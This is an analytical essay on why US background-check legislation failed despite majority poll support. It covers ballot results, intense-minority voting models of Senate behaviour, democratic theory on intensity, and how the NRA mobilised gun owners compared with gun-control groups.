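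In the four states, the background check measures ran an average of about two points behind Clinton's share of the two-party vote. Clinton won 51 percent of that vote nationally, so the same shortfall would give background checks about 49 percent nationwide. Four states are too few to distinguish 49 percent from 51, but their results make a national vote of 80 or 90 percent very hard to believe.

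Moore, writing for the media-criticism group FAIR, objected that Clinton had not done better than the gun measures in any of the four states. That is true of shares of all votes cast, because third-party candidates took votes from both Clinton and Trump. But a ballot question has only two answers, so the two-party share is the fairer comparison, and on that basis Clinton did better in every state except Washington. Clinton also won Maine, where background checks lost. Moore's most impressive example, a Washington measure that beat Clinton by 17 points, was the 2016 red-flag law rather than a background check measure.

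More broadly, he objected to treating the ballot as the better test of what people think. He argued that pollsters push people to choose an answer, then count those who barely care together with those who care a lot. The 80 or 90 percent was therefore probably inflated from the start. This helps explain the gap, but he also concedes much of Cohn's point that the headline number means little.

Mellman (2022) made a stronger defense of the polls in *Polls vs. initiative results*. Mark Mellman, a Democratic pollster, worked for the Nevada campaign, so he had a stake in the argument but also evidence that outsiders lacked. His firm tested several versions of ballot language that lawyers had written for the same measure, and support differed by 25 points depending on the wording. Nevadans voted on a single long sentence about amending Chapter 202 of the state's statutes, with exceptions for "certain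 circumstances."

Mellman also blamed the opposing campaign, which told voters that lending a gun to a niece on a hunting trip would make them criminals. The measure exempted such loans, and supporters ran ads in which law enforcement said so, but the attack still persuaded voters. Mellman had warned his clients from the beginning that more than half of Nevada's voters were gun owners, Republicans or both, and that the campaign would be in trouble if those voters came to see the measure as a test of their identity. Republican leaders and gun groups worked to make them see it that way.

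These are good reasons to think that many Nevadans who voted no didn't oppose background checks themselves, but weaker reasons to think that Congress has been ignoring a majority of nine in ten. Bills in Congress are also long and legalistic, and they face the same kind of opposition campaign, as Manchin-Toomey did in 2013. Legislators have to consider what voters will think of a bill after hearing the attacks on it.

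Gun owners seem particularly open to such arguments. *Gun owners' assessment of gun safety policy* found that 73 percent of gun owners supported universal background checks when asked about them in general. When they could give a conditional answer, only 20 percent supported the checks unconditionally, 17 percent opposed them unconditionally, and 63 percent said it depended on the provisions. An opponent can turn people in that last group against a bill by pointing to one provision they dislike, real or invented, without convincing them that background checks are wrong.

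### Soft or apathetic?

Majority support for background checks could be soft, meaning it shrinks when people have to decide on an actual measure, or apathetic, meaning people keep favoring the measure but do little to get it passed, or both. Better drafting and a better answer to the hunting-niece ad would help with softness, but they wouldn't get apathetic supporters to phone their senators.

The ballot results are mainly evidence that support for background checks is soft. Someone who was already voting for president in 2016 only had to mark one more box to support them, and a halfhearted yes counted as much as a passionate no. Apathy could explain a result like Nevada's only if many supporters stayed home or left the question blank. Many people who would have said yes to a pollster must have voted no.

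The two weaknesses are connected, since in Robinson's experiments the people who changed their answers were mostly those with weak views. But a person can firmly favor background checks and still never choose a candidate because of them. Ballot measures and ordinary poll questions can't detect this, so pollsters also have to ask people how much they care about the issue and what they have done about it.

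A majority of Americans probably did support the 2013 amendment, but the share was probably much closer to Gallup's 65 percent than to 90, and lower in Republican states. Cohn's extrapolation to around half nationally may be too low for that amendment, because the measures in Nevada and Maine covered most private sales, whereas Manchin-Toomey applied only to gun shows and advertised sales. Narrower measures have done better. In November 2000, background checks for gun-show sales won about 70 percent of the vote in Colorado and about 62 percent in Oregon.

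Support was lower in Republican states, so it is not very surprising that both senators from Wyoming and both from Oklahoma voted no. The no votes are harder to explain in states such as Florida, Ohio, Wisconsin and New Hampshire, where the two senators split on the amendment. In those states, Pew and the Washington Post found that 49 percent of people were unhappy it had failed and 36 percent were pleased. The senators who voted no there apparently sided with the smaller group.

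## Why would an elected politician side with a smaller group of voters?

A politician can sometimes win more votes by siding with a smaller group than with a larger one. An issue affects an election result only if it changes how people vote, and a minority may contain more people whose votes depend on the issue than the majority does. Economists and political scientists have modeled this formally, and one team has tested it on nearly two decades of Senate votes about guns.

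### One vote for many issues

A voter gets one vote for a Senate seat and has to use it to judge everything the senator has done, on taxes, health care, wars and guns. Someone who favors background checks but cares more about the economy will usually pick the candidate who seems better on the economy, even if that candidate opposes background checks.

The economists Timothy Besley and Stephen Coate argued in 2008 that this bundling leaves voters with little control over issues that most of them consider secondary. John List and Daniel Sturm had described single-issue voters as an exception in 2006. They compared governors who could run again with those barred by term limits, and found that the hope of re-election influenced what states spent on the environment. Bouton, Conconi and colleagues applied the argument to gun policy in the Senate in *The Tyranny of the Single Minded* (2019).

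Guns are a secondary issue for most Americans. Even in 2017, the year a gunman killed 58 people in Las Vegas, fewer than 2 percent told Gallup that gun control was the country's most important problem, as Bouton and colleagues note.

Few voters follow how their representatives vote. *A Theory of Intensity, Electoral Competition, and Costly Political Action* (Hill 2022) quotes a member of Congress who said, "There isn't one voter in 20,000 who knows my voting record," except on the one thing that affects that voter.

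### A worked example

Suppose 80 percent of a state's voters favor a background-check bill and 20 percent oppose it. If 5 percent of supporters and 30 percent of opponents would vote for or against their senator because of this bill alone, those single-issue voters make up 4 percent and 6 percent of all voters. In this invented example, the senator could win more votes by siding with the bill's opponents, even though there are fewer of them.

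| | Supporters of the bill | Opponents of the bill |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all voters | 80% | 20% |
| Share of the group who would switch their vote over it | 5% | 30% |
| Votes at stake | 4 points | 6 points |

A senator who votes for the bill keeps the 4 points and loses the 6, and the reverse happens if she votes against it. Supporting the bill therefore lowers her vote share by 2 points. If she would have won 51 to 49 after opposing it, she loses 49 to 51 after supporting it, even though four in five of her voters wanted the bill.

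The opinions of the other 90 percent of voters don't affect her calculation. Suppose a campaign for background checks wins over half of the lukewarm opponents. Support in the polls rises from 80 to 87 percent, but the senator still stands to lose 6 points by voting for the bill and 4 by voting against it. The campaign would do better to work on existing supporters than to raise the poll numbers. If 7.5 percent of those supporters were ready to switch their votes, instead of 5 percent, she would stand to lose 6 points either way.

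The same arithmetic shows how low intensity differs from the soft support seen in ballot measures. If hostile ads cut support from 80 to 65 percent, but only lukewarm supporters changed sides, the senator would face the same 4 and 6 points. Soft support would therefore hardly affect her re-election, though it would matter a great deal in a referendum on the bill.

The example assumes that the switchers know how she voted and that she has a real chance of winning their votes. A Democratic senator can't lose the vote of a gun owner who always votes Republican. An angry supporter who stays home shrinks her margin by half as much as one who votes for her challenger. So besides the number of passionate people on each side, a senator needs to know how many of them would otherwise vote for her.

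### Weighing votes against convictions

Senators also have their own opinions, and their parties expect them to vote a certain way. Bouton and colleagues modeled a politician who cares about both re-election and policy. She votes on a gun-control bill in each of the two periods of her term, then runs for re-election.

The voters come in three groups. Most of them, for simplicity, don't care about guns at all. The other two groups are intense minorities, one for gun rights and one for gun control. A group's strength is its size multiplied by its intensity, so a group of 10 percent can be as strong as one of 20 percent if its members care twice as much. The benefit to the politician of a pro-gun vote is proportional to

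*m* × (*n*<sub>r</sub> × *i*<sub>r</sub> − *n*<sub>c</sub> × *i*<sub>c</sub>)

where *n* is a group's size and *i* its intensity, for gun rights (r) and gun control (c), and *m* is the chance that voters know about the vote on election day. That chance is higher for recent votes, because people forget or never learn about old ones.

A politician who favors gun control weighs this benefit against her dislike of voting against her beliefs. Suppose she will give up at most one point of the vote to follow her convictions, and that 30 percent of voters will remember what she did early in her term and 60 percent what she did late in it. Her behavior then depends on the gun-rights group's lead over the gun-control group when everyone remembers, which was 2 points in the worked example.

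| Lead of the gun-rights group | Cost of supporting gun control early | Cost of supporting it late | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 0.3 points | 0.6 points | Supports it both times |
| 2 points | 0.6 points | 1.2 points | Supports it early, opposes it late |
| 4 points | 1.2 points | 2.4 points | Opposes it both times |

A senator who favors gun control changes sides during her term only if the gun-rights minority is moderately strong. If it is weak, she can ignore it for her whole term. If it is very strong, even a half-forgotten vote for gun control would lose her too much support, so she never casts one. A senator who agrees with the gun-rights group has no conflict, so her position doesn't change during the term. The same is true of a senator who is retiring or whose seat is so safe that losing a few points would make no difference.

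The economists could therefore look for an election proximity effect, in which Democrats become more pro-gun as their elections approach. Convictions shouldn't depend on how close an election is, so if Democrats do change in this way, they are probably worried about voters.

### Fifteen gun votes in the Senate

The Senate is a good place to look for an answer because its members serve six-year terms and a third of them face election every two years. Whenever a gun bill comes up, some senators are close to an election and others are years away.

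Bouton and colleagues studied 15 Senate roll-call votes between 1994 and 2012, taken from a list of important votes kept by Gun Owners of America, a gun-rights group. The group wanted senators to vote yes on all 15. One, in May 1999, was an attempt to kill the amendment requiring background checks at gun shows. Another, in 2009, was on letting people carry concealed guns across state lines. The economists had no direct measure of what each senator believed, so they assumed that Democrats favored gun control and Republicans opposed it.

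Democratic senators within two years of an election voted pro-gun 7 to 8.5 percentage points more often than Democrats earlier in their terms. When the economists compared each senator's own votes at different times, the difference was about 10 points. This second comparison guards against the possibility that the Democrats who were near an election when guns came up were just more conservative. The economists give the example of Tom Harkin of Iowa, who voted pro-gun only once, in 2008, on the only gun vote that fell in the last two years of one of his terms.

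The result is suggestive, but it rests on only 15 votes. Each estimate has a standard error of about 4 points, so an estimate of 7 points is consistent with anything from no effect to an effect of about 15 points. Comparing senators with themselves gives somewhat firmer estimates, but the true effect could still be as small as 1 or 2 points.

Republicans became about 3 points more pro-gun near elections, but that shift was not statistically significant and could easily be due to chance. Given the margins of error, it is also not clearly different from the Democrats' 7-point shift. There is therefore stronger evidence that Democrats moved than that only Democrats did.

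Democrats who were retiring or had safe seats didn't change significantly either, as the model predicts. This is weak support because each group had only 14 senators, so a change as large as everyone else's could have gone undetected. The estimates for retiring senators range from 14 points less pro-gun near the end of a term to 9 points more, depending on what else the economists controlled for. Some of those senators had left to seek or take another office, so they may still have cared about votes. Safe senators, defined as those who had won their last election by more than about 42 points, had an estimated change of between 0 and 4 points.

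The most distinctive prediction was that senators would change position only where the gun-rights minority was medium-sized. The economists measured its size by subscriptions per thousand residents to two NRA magazines, *American Rifleman* and *American Hunter*. This measure doesn't simply separate red states from blue ones, since Oregon and Washington had more subscribers per person than Texas and Georgia. Near elections, Democrats became more pro-gun in states with middling subscription rates but showed no clear change where rates were very low or very high. A general drift to the right before elections would not easily explain that pattern.

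*Guns and Votes* (2014), an earlier version of the paper that covered only guns, reached similar conclusions. It uses much of the same evidence, so it doesn't independently confirm them.

Bouton and colleagues thought votes were a better explanation than money for why politicians side with gun owners, because gun groups on both sides spent little by Washington standards. Spending on gun lobbying was about 2 percent of what the finance or health industries spent, and about a fifth of what construction spent. The magazine result also fits an explanation based on votes, since the number of gun enthusiasts in a state directly affects a senator's election.

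### How much could this explain in 2013?

The study stops in 2012, so its 15 votes don't include Manchin-Toomey, but its results give a rough idea of how much approaching elections could have mattered in April 2013. Democrats and their allies had 55 seats, and about 18 of those senators would normally have been in the last two years of their terms. If each was 8 to 10 percentage points more likely to vote pro-gun as a result, that would account for one or two of the five votes the amendment lacked.

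The four Democrats who opposed it on substance fit the theory fairly well. Pryor, Begich and Baucus held seats that were up for election in 2014. Heitkamp had just entered the Senate and would not face voters until 2018, so an approaching election cannot explain her vote. She may have agreed with the opponents, or she may have thought that North Dakota's gun owners were strong enough to defeat her even years after the vote.

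As her case shows, the test detects senators who change their behavior during a term but misses those who fear gun owners so much that they vote with them for the whole term. The total influence of an intense minority could therefore be much larger than one or two votes.

Many of those steady pro-gun votes may have nothing to do with fear. Most of the senators who blocked Manchin-Toomey were Republicans, and a Republican who dislikes gun control has the same voting record as one who privately favors it but always fears the next primary. Once the parties have divided over guns, we can't tell these senators apart by counting their votes near elections.

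### The environment and abortion

If senators respond to how strongly voters care about an issue, they should do so for causes on the left as well. Bouton and colleagues chose to study the environment because they thought the voters who cared most about it favored regulation. Groups such as Greenpeace and the National Wildlife Federation have members who care intensely about environmental rules. Many voters dislike the rules, and in 2017, 35 percent of Americans told Gallup that economic growth should have priority over environmental protection. But people who dislike environmental rules tend to dislike taxes and regulation in general, and few of them choose a senator based on clean air or wetlands policy.

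On environmental votes, Republicans should be the ones who change as an election approaches. The economists studied 397 votes between 1971 and 2012, from a list kept by the League of Conservation Voters. Republicans were about 2 percentage points more likely to vote for environmental protection in the last two years of their terms, or a little over 1 point when the economists compared each senator's votes only with that senator's own votes at other times. Among Republicans who were not retiring, the difference was nearly 3 points. Democrats' voting did not change.

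The environmental sample is much larger than the one for guns, with more than 37,000 individual votes against 1,460, so the estimates are more precise. The effect is very small, at 1 or 2 points, which means a Republican senator would cast one or two extra green votes in every hundred. Still, the direction is useful evidence, because if senators simply became more conservative before elections, Republicans should have cast fewer green votes.

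Abortion has intense minorities of similar strength on both sides, including members of abortion-rights groups and of groups such as the National Right to Life Committee. A senator who changes sides would please one minority and lose the other. In 51 votes between 1997 and 2012, neither party's senators noticeably changed how they voted as elections approached, which is what the economists expected if the two sides cancelled each other out.

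Party loyalty could also explain why senators' votes on abortion didn't shift. Democratic and Republican senators were 72 points apart on abortion, compared with about 42 on guns and 38 on the environment. With the parties that far apart, few senators may have wanted to change sides, and few voters would have believed them if they had. We would expect the same result whether the minorities on each side were evenly matched or party loyalty left them no influence.

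The comparison still suggests that a politician who favored background checks did not need most of the public to become passionate about them. An intense group of supporters about as strong as the opposing group would have been enough to remove the penalty for voting yes.

### How politicians find out who cares

So far, we have assumed that the politician knows how strongly each group feels. In practice she has to guess, and voters have reasons to exaggerate. Seth Hill, a political scientist at the University of California, San Diego, built a model of this problem and later developed it into a book, *Frustrated Majorities* (Hill 2022).

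Hill's simplest model has three voters and two candidates who want only to win. Two of the voters want a law and the third doesn't. Getting the preferred policy is worth 1 to a lukewarm voter and more than 2 to an intense one. Other things, such as a scandal or a recession, also affect each person's vote, so agreeing with a voter makes a candidate more likely to win that vote but doesn't guarantee it. Agreement raises the odds more when the voter cares more. Both candidates therefore side with the lone opponent if they believe he cares at least as much as the other two combined. The majority can lose because of competition for votes alone, even though neither candidate takes money from the opponent, misunderstands what the majority wants or needs sixty votes in a Senate.

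The candidates know what each voter wants but not how much he cares about it. A strong opponent of background checks could tell a pollster that he cares enormously, but a lukewarm opponent could just as easily say the same. To prove it, he has to do something that a lukewarm opponent wouldn't bother to do, such as spending his Saturday at a rally, giving money, volunteering or driving to a senator's town hall meeting.

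In one of Hill's numerical examples, a quarter of voters are intense. Getting the policy they want is worth 6 to them and 1 to lukewarm voters, and the effort of taking action subtracts 0.5625. An opponent who acts gets his way only if both supporters are lukewarm, and the chance of that is 0.75 × 0.75, or about 56 percent. If he is intense, his expected gain is 0.5625 × 6, or about 3.4, which leaves about 2.8 after subtracting the effort. If he is lukewarm, his expected gain is 0.5625 × 1, which the effort cancels out. The effort is just large enough that a lukewarm opponent gains nothing by acting, so the politician can believe that an opponent who acts is intense.

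In the model, when few people care intensely, one possible outcome is that only the minority ever acts. The majority usually gets its way without acting, so even its most committed members consider action a waste of effort. When intense feeling is more common, either committed people on both sides act, or one part of the majority acts while the rest rely on it. So although some silent supporters of a popular bill don't care much about it, others may care a great deal and expect it to pass without their help.

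A single letter makes very little difference in a state with millions of voters, so even a passionate opponent might leave the writing to others. In the article, Hill avoids this free-rider problem by assuming that candidates believe a group is intense only if every member acts, which makes each person's contribution decisive. This is the least convincing step in the argument, because no senator expects to hear from every gun owner in the state. In *Model Extensions* (2022), a chapter of the book, Hill discusses a change to the model that deals with the problem.

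Group identity may better explain why people act without needing to believe that their own phone call will decide anything. In *Tyranny of the Minority*, Bishin uses social psychology to explain why politicians listen to small groups, which he calls subconstituencies. People who identify strongly with a group care more about its issues, know more about them and take part more in politics.

### Does the theory fit the gun case?

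*Politicians Side with Intense Minorities* (Hill 2022) applies the theory to two American cases. In the early 2000s, majorities wanted federal funding for embryonic stem cell research, but federal policy stayed restrictive for most of the decade. After the Sandy Hook shooting, large majorities favored new gun laws, but Congress passed none. Hill finds that an intense minority appears to have shown how strongly it opposed the gun laws through political action that took time, effort or money.

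The majority lost in both cases. These cases show that the theory can describe such defeats, but they give little idea of how often an equally intense minority fails. Hill argues in *Model Extensions* that candidates ignore an intense minority if it is too small for its intensity. To predict a vote, someone would have to measure the minority's size and intensity beforehand.

Reviewers have objected that it is hard to compare an email with a donation or a day at a rally, and harder still if some people care but can't spare the money or the time. Hill answers part of this objection by pointing out that $1,000 is a much bigger sacrifice for someone living paycheck to paycheck than for a billionaire, so a politician should give it more weight. This answer works only if politicians know who is making the sacrifice and adjust for it.

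A different criticism is that politicians often don't know what the majority wants. If a senator judges opinion by her mail and her town hall meetings, the people who write or attend may convince her that they are the majority. She would vote the same way as Hill's candidate but for a different reason. Heitkamp's explanation in 2013, that she had heard overwhelmingly from North Dakotans, is consistent with either reason. The difference matters to campaigners because a good poll might change the mind of a senator who has misread her state, but not of one who has read it correctly and is counting the voters who would switch.

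Reviewers also objected that politicians know more about intensity than Hill assumes, because they have polls on it. This weakens his argument less than it seems to, because a candidate who knew exactly how much everyone cared would still side with a minority that cared enough. Voters would just no longer need rallies and letters to show her how much they cared. Polls may not help her much anyway. They commonly measure intensity by asking people whether they agree "strongly" or "somewhat", but as Kendall and Carey (1968) pointed out in *The “Intensity” Problem and Democratic Theory*, it is doubtful that the answers capture the kind of intensity that matters in politics.

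Researchers also disagree about whether issues decide many votes. Much research on elections treats votes as expressions of party attachment or group identity. Hill (2022), in *Issues of Intensity Explain Vote Choice*, uses evidence from the 2016 presidential election to argue that the issues people care about do influence their choice. But if party loyalty usually outweighs issues, far fewer people could switch their votes over guns than say they would.

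The reviewer for the magazine Choice observed that the book's central idea was not new. Obama had given much the same explanation from the Rose Garden. Hill showed that the explanation is coherent and that intensity alone would be enough to defeat a majority. This doesn't establish that intensity alone defeated the majority in 2013, when the Senate also had a sixty-vote threshold and two parties that disagreed about guns.

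### Should an intense minority get its way?

The political scientist Robert Dahl was less sure than many people that the defeat of a popular bill is a failure of democracy. In *A Preface to Democratic Theory* (1956), he asked what should happen when most people slightly prefer one policy and a minority passionately prefers another. Majority rule counts each person equally, however much they care, and Dahl wrote that "probably no one would advocate the Rule for every situation."

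Kendall and Carey illustrate the problem with two couples deciding what to do after dinner. They can play bridge, go to a movie, listen to music or sit and talk. Three have only mild preferences. The fourth, Mr. Smith, is exhausted and can't face anything but talking. Most people would probably let him have his way, and that would make the evening more pleasant.

In 1960, Henry Mayo, another political theorist, considered an extreme case in which a lukewarm majority of 50 percent plus one overrules a passionate minority of 50 percent minus one. He accepted that this would offend common sense and fairness but called the case artificial. Kendall and Carey report that he thought it would not arise, except possibly with permanent or alienated minorities.

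Hill defends the minority on utilitarian grounds, by adding up everyone's gains and losses. In the three-voter model, letting the intense voter win takes 1 from each of two lukewarm voters and gives him more than 2. But total welfare rises only if he cares more than five times as much as they do, because the time and money people spend showing how much they care also count as losses. The majority always does worse than it would if nobody could show how much they cared. The calculation also leaves out harm to bystanders, such as from a violent protest, which would raise the threshold.

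This is a reason for politicians to pay attention to intensity, but it doesn't follow that gun owners deserved to win in 2013. Nobody has measured whether the opponents cared five times as much as the supporters, and there is no way to do so with Hill's model. Kendall and Carey thought a government should take strong feelings into account to keep people's cooperation, but they also rejected the idea that preferences should prevail just because they are intense. The history of slavery is a good reason to agree with them. Hill recounts that Dahl blamed the Civil War on intense preferences about the western territories, where slaveholders wanted to extend slavery.

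Dahl doubted that any set of rules could solve the problem. According to Wikisum's *Dahl*, an old set of graduate students' notes on the book, he concluded that neither judicial review nor the equal representation of states in the Senate solves it. Giving Wyoming as many senators as California, for example, protects people in Wyoming whether or not they feel strongly about a bill.

Hill cites research by Gregory Wawro and Eric Schickler arguing that before 1917, filibustering a bill was hard work, and that senators did it to show how much they cared. Now a senator can filibuster simply by objecting, so the sixty-vote threshold helps 41 indifferent opponents as much as 41 passionate ones.

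The utilitarian defense has another weakness on guns, because it gives weight to people who know what is at stake for them and can make politicians notice. A gun owner knows that a background-check law will apply to his next private sale. If the law would save lives, most of the people it would save don't know that they are among them, so they can't write to their senators about it. Some bereaved parents speak for them, but gun owners far outnumber those parents.

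## Why did gun-rights supporters care more, and do they still?

For decades, opponents of gun control were more likely than supporters to write to politicians, give money and choose candidates because of guns. But they did not tell pollsters that they felt more strongly about the issue. The way the NRA organized gun owners explains much of their greater activity. Gun-control supporters have since become more active, and by some measures they have caught up.

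### Strong feelings and political action

In 1978, pollsters asked a national sample of Americans about a law that would require a police permit to buy a gun. Using the answers, Schuman and Presser (1981), in *Attitude-action Connection and the Issue of Gun Control*, found that supporters of the law reported slightly stronger feelings than opponents, contrary to the common claim. But opponents were markedly more likely to have written a letter or given money.

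Opponents of gun control who considered the issue very important were likely to act on it, while supporters of gun control who also considered it very important were not. Schuman and Presser suggested that gun-rights groups were better organized.

*The Gun Control Paradox*, an article by the two sociologists in Contexts, describes a 2011 repeat of the survey. This time 57 percent of people favored the permit law and 43 percent opposed it. Supporters again reported stronger feelings, but opponents gave a candidate's position on permits more weight when voting for Congress. Thirteen percent of opponents had both written to an official and given money, compared with 3 percent of supporters.

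In a group of 1,000 people, that is about 56 very active opponents and 17 very active supporters. A politician who judged public opinion by these activists would have thought people opposed permits by three to one. John Sides compared the two surveys for Washington Monthly and found that the gap in action was larger in 2011 than in 1978, although the pollsters had used different methods.

In a Pew survey in May 2013, a few weeks after the Manchin-Toomey amendment failed, 41 percent of people who put gun rights first said they would not vote for a candidate who disagreed with them on guns, even if they agreed on most other issues. Among people who put gun control first, 31 percent said the same. DeSilver reported for Pew that 45 percent of the gun-rights group had taken at least one of four political actions on the issue, compared with 26 percent of the gun-control group.

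The two groups were almost the same size, so about 20 percent of the public would have rejected a candidate for supporting gun control and 16 percent for opposing it. If everyone had done as they said, a senator could have lost four points more by angering the gun-rights side. But that would make about a third of Americans single-issue voters on guns, which is hard to believe when only 4 percent had called guns the country's biggest problem a month earlier. The comparison is still useful if both sides exaggerated by about the same amount.

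None of these questions was about background checks. Most people who put gun rights first also tell pollsters they favor the checks. Some of them would reject a candidate who wanted to ban rifles but not one who wanted to check buyers at gun shows, so the surveys may overstate how much intense opposition a background-check bill faces.

Pew Research Center's *Supporters of stricter gun laws are less likely to contact elected officials* (2017) reports that, as of spring 2017, 21 percent of gun owners had ever contacted a public official about gun policy, compared with 12 percent of non-owners. The gap in donations was wider, as 28 percent of owners and 10 percent of non-owners had given to a group that takes a position on guns. But only about a third of American adults own guns, so non-owners made up roughly half of the people who had contacted an official.

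So gun-rights supporters did more, even though they did not report stronger feelings. In Hill's model of intense minorities, action is what counts, because anyone can tell a pollster that they care. But campaigners need to know why gun-control supporters did less. If they only said they cared, there was little to organize. If they did care but nobody had given them anything useful to do, better organizations could have closed the gap in activity.

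### How the NRA gave gun owners a shared identity

Union Army officers were unhappy with how badly their troops shot in the Civil War, and in 1871 a group of veterans founded the NRA to teach marksmanship, according to Bunk's *The Rise of the NRA*. The NRA still runs firearms programs, which draw more than a million people a year, according to political scientist Matthew Lacombe's *This is how the NRA politically weaponized its membership* (Good Authority, 2017).

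Services like these help with the free-rider problem. A gun owner who would leave the lobbying to others may still join for the training, the competitions or the magazine, and the NRA can spend his dues on politics. Lacombe argues that the programs also teach people what it means to be a gun owner, which makes them more willing to take action themselves.

His main evidence comes from the NRA's flagship magazine, *American Rifleman*. He collected every issue from 1930 to 2008, including 422 editorials on gun control. Little of the magazine existed in digital form, so he borrowed hard copies and microfilm from libraries and spent a week scanning at NRA headquarters, as he recalls in Columbia Journalism Review's *What can we learn from decades of NRA editorials?* (2018).

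The NRA promoted a political identity for gun owners in 80 percent of those editorials, according to Northwestern Institute for Policy Research's *The Political Weaponization of Gun Owners*. The editorials called people who wanted gun control "fanatic," "hysterical" and "Communist." Sociologist David Yamane's blog post *On “The Political Weaponization of Gun Owners” by the National Rifle Association* (Gun Culture 2.0, 2020) lists the ten most common compliments for gun owners. "Law abiding" and "peaceable" come first, and others include "average citizens" and "freedom loving." Lacombe pointed out that most of these qualities have no inherent connection with owning a gun.

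In one July 2002 editorial, the NRA's Wayne LaPierre opposed a bipartisan Senate bill to require background checks at gun shows, an idea he had called reasonable in 1999. As Columbia Journalism Review recounts, he described gun buyers as "peaceable Americans" and the other side as "our enemies." He warned readers that the bill would eventually affect all of them and asked them to write, call or email their members of Congress.

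A reader who accepted this description would see the bill as an insult as well as an inconvenience. Lacombe found that nearly three-quarters of the editorials presented gun regulation as an attack on gun owners' identity. The NRA relied much less on technical arguments that gun control would fail to reduce crime.

Lacombe then looked for the same language in more than 3,200 letters about guns that four newspapers printed between 1930 and 2008. Nearly two-thirds of the pro-gun letters used it. Far fewer than half of the pro-regulation letters mentioned any group identity, and those that did usually portrayed the NRA as a villain. Praise for gun owners appeared in the editorials before it appeared in the letters.

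That order suggests that the NRA did more than repeat what its members already thought. But it borrowed themes for the identity from rural life and military service, as Lacombe acknowledges in Good Authority. Gun owners might also have united without much encouragement whenever Congress considered a new gun law.

Only about one in five gun owners belongs to the NRA, the researcher Abbey Vegter notes in the University of Kansas' *Gun owners are more politically active, study finds* (2018), so she suspects that the NRA alone doesn't explain their political activity. People's reasons for owning guns may also have changed. Someone who owns a gun because he considers it a constitutional right already has a political reason for owning it, while someone who keeps a rifle for deer season may not think of hunting as a large part of who he is.

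Lacombe and Howat tried to measure this identity directly in a survey. People who had contact with the NRA identified more strongly as gun owners, and people with a stronger identity were more inclined to act against gun regulations, whether or not they owned a gun. The survey cannot show whether the NRA created the identity or attracted people who already had it, though both probably happened.

### The 1977 takeover and the candidate grades

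The NRA seems to have been politically active long before activists took it over at its 1977 annual meeting in Cincinnati. Yamane's *How A-Political Was the National Rifle Association Before the Cincinnati Revolt* (Gun Culture 2.0, 2017) questions the common account that it was an apolitical sporting club until then. Literary Hub's *Not-So-Good Guys with Guns* describes how the early NRA presented itself as a willing partner in regulating firearms while privately urging its members to oppose many restrictions. By the 1930s, NRA members were already sending Congress far more letters and making far more calls than supporters of gun control were, according to Lacombe.

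The 1977 meeting had more effect on the NRA's choice of allies. Lacombe's *A Culmination and a Crossroads* (2021) traces the NRA's alignment with the Republican Party to the takeover at that meeting and to the group's endorsement of Ronald Reagan for president in 1980. The NRA now had allies who could keep gun bills from coming up, so it did not need to rouse its members against each one. For many of those members, owning a gun also became part of being a Republican.

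Success made it harder for the NRA to rally gun owners through alarm, because owners who feel safe have less reason to act. Lacombe argues that the NRA responded by exaggerating the threats to gun rights and warning about new ones, including the news media, the United Nations and the billionaire George Soros. It could rally gun owners more easily after defeats, and it thrived after Congress passed the Gun Control Act in 1968 and the Brady Act in 1993. According to The New Republic, its membership grew from three million to five million while Barack Obama was president.

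The NRA's political committee turned this identity into votes by grading politicians on guns. Members can use the grades to find out which candidate to oppose without looking up roll-call votes. That gave weight to the NRA's warning in 2013 that it would count the Manchin-Toomey vote in its grades.

The grades were not always reliable. The American Prospect (2001) reports that in the 1994 elections the NRA gave "A" ratings to borderline Republicans and was much stricter with Democrats. A researcher at Handgun Control, an opposing group, made the accusation, but a former senior NRA official confirmed the pattern. According to Ballotpedia, the NRA also has an open policy of favoring pro-gun incumbents in its endorsements, which rewards them for voting its way.

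### Does the NRA change election results?

After Donald Trump won the presidency in 2016, the NRA's lobbying arm, NRA-ILA, said its power to mobilize voters came from the "unique passion of NRA members and gun owners." Many of its critics think the power comes from money.

The NRA's donations to candidates are too small to explain much. They averaged about $2,000 each, according to WNYC's *How Much Does the NRA Influence Elections?*. The NRA planned to spend about $5 million in total on the 1996 elections, roughly what it had spent in 1994, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NRA's Still Flexing Its Muscle as Some Question Its Influence*. But its whole budget was about $250 million in 2012, and it used its money to reach gun owners as well as politicians. Because the NRA needs money to mobilize voters, money and votes are not really rival explanations.

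A study of state gun laws by Gary Reich and Jay Barth fits this view. Barth told Grossmann that NRA spending helped loosen gun laws only in states where gun sales had jumped around Obama's two elections, which the researchers took as a sign that gun owners feared new federal laws. Where gun owners were alarmed but the NRA was not involved, legislatures did not respond much.

Researchers have found that NRA endorsements have a small effect on elections. *The Impact of Political Interests in the 1994 and 1996 Congressional Elections* (Kenny, McBurnett and Bordua, 2004) found that in contested House races in 1994, an endorsement helped Republican challengers most, Republican incumbents somewhat, and Democrats much less. The effects were much smaller for everyone in 1996. ThinkProgress' *The Myth of NRA Dominance Part III* puts the gain for Republican challengers at about two percentage points.

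Paul Waldman, a liberal journalist, found the same two-point gain in House races from 2004 to 2010, after accounting for each candidate's spending and how Republican the district was. He found no significant benefit for incumbents of either party or for Republicans seeking open seats. In Truthout's *The Myth of NRA Dominance Part II*, he counts 1,038 endorsements over the four elections. Only four endorsed challengers won by margins small enough for two points to have made the difference. An NRA spokesman dismissed the study in comments to reporters.

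The count of four wins out of 1,038 endorsements leaves out much of what a lobbying group wants. It misses Democrats who vote with the NRA to avoid a fight. In five Ohio congressional districts in 2010, WNYC notes, both candidates had "A" ratings, so the gun-rights side was going to win either way. A senator in a close race also has good reason to worry about two percentage points.

Gun owners may also know how to vote without an endorsement. Exit polls from the 1994 races for governor found that they voted differently from other voters whether or not the NRA had endorsed anyone. The difference was greater in close contests and in states with strict gun laws. So gun owners' votes could have a large effect even if endorsements have a small one.

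In September 2013, after Colorado had passed new gun laws, opponents of the laws forced recall elections for two Democratic state senators and removed both, including the senate president, John Morse. About 38 percent fewer people voted in Morse's district than in 2010, as DeSilver notes, so the people most upset about guns made up a larger share of voters than they would have in an ordinary election.

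### Why gun control had no comparable movement

By the end of the 20th century, about one in three American adults had a friend or relative who had survived a shooting or died from one. Yet *Disarmed* (Goss, 2006) estimates that national and state gun-control groups together had at most 268,000 members in the early 2000s. That was about 7 percent of the NRA's membership. Mothers Against Drunk Driving had reached 3.2 million members a decade earlier.

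Kristin Goss, a political scientist, studied why people who favored stricter gun laws did so little to get them, and rejected the explanation that they did not care. In a 1987 poll, 9 percent of Americans said they cared enough about promoting gun control to take a personal role in a movement, and 10 percent said the same about opposing it. But in 1996, gun-rights supporters were about twice as likely as gun-control supporters to have acted on the issue.

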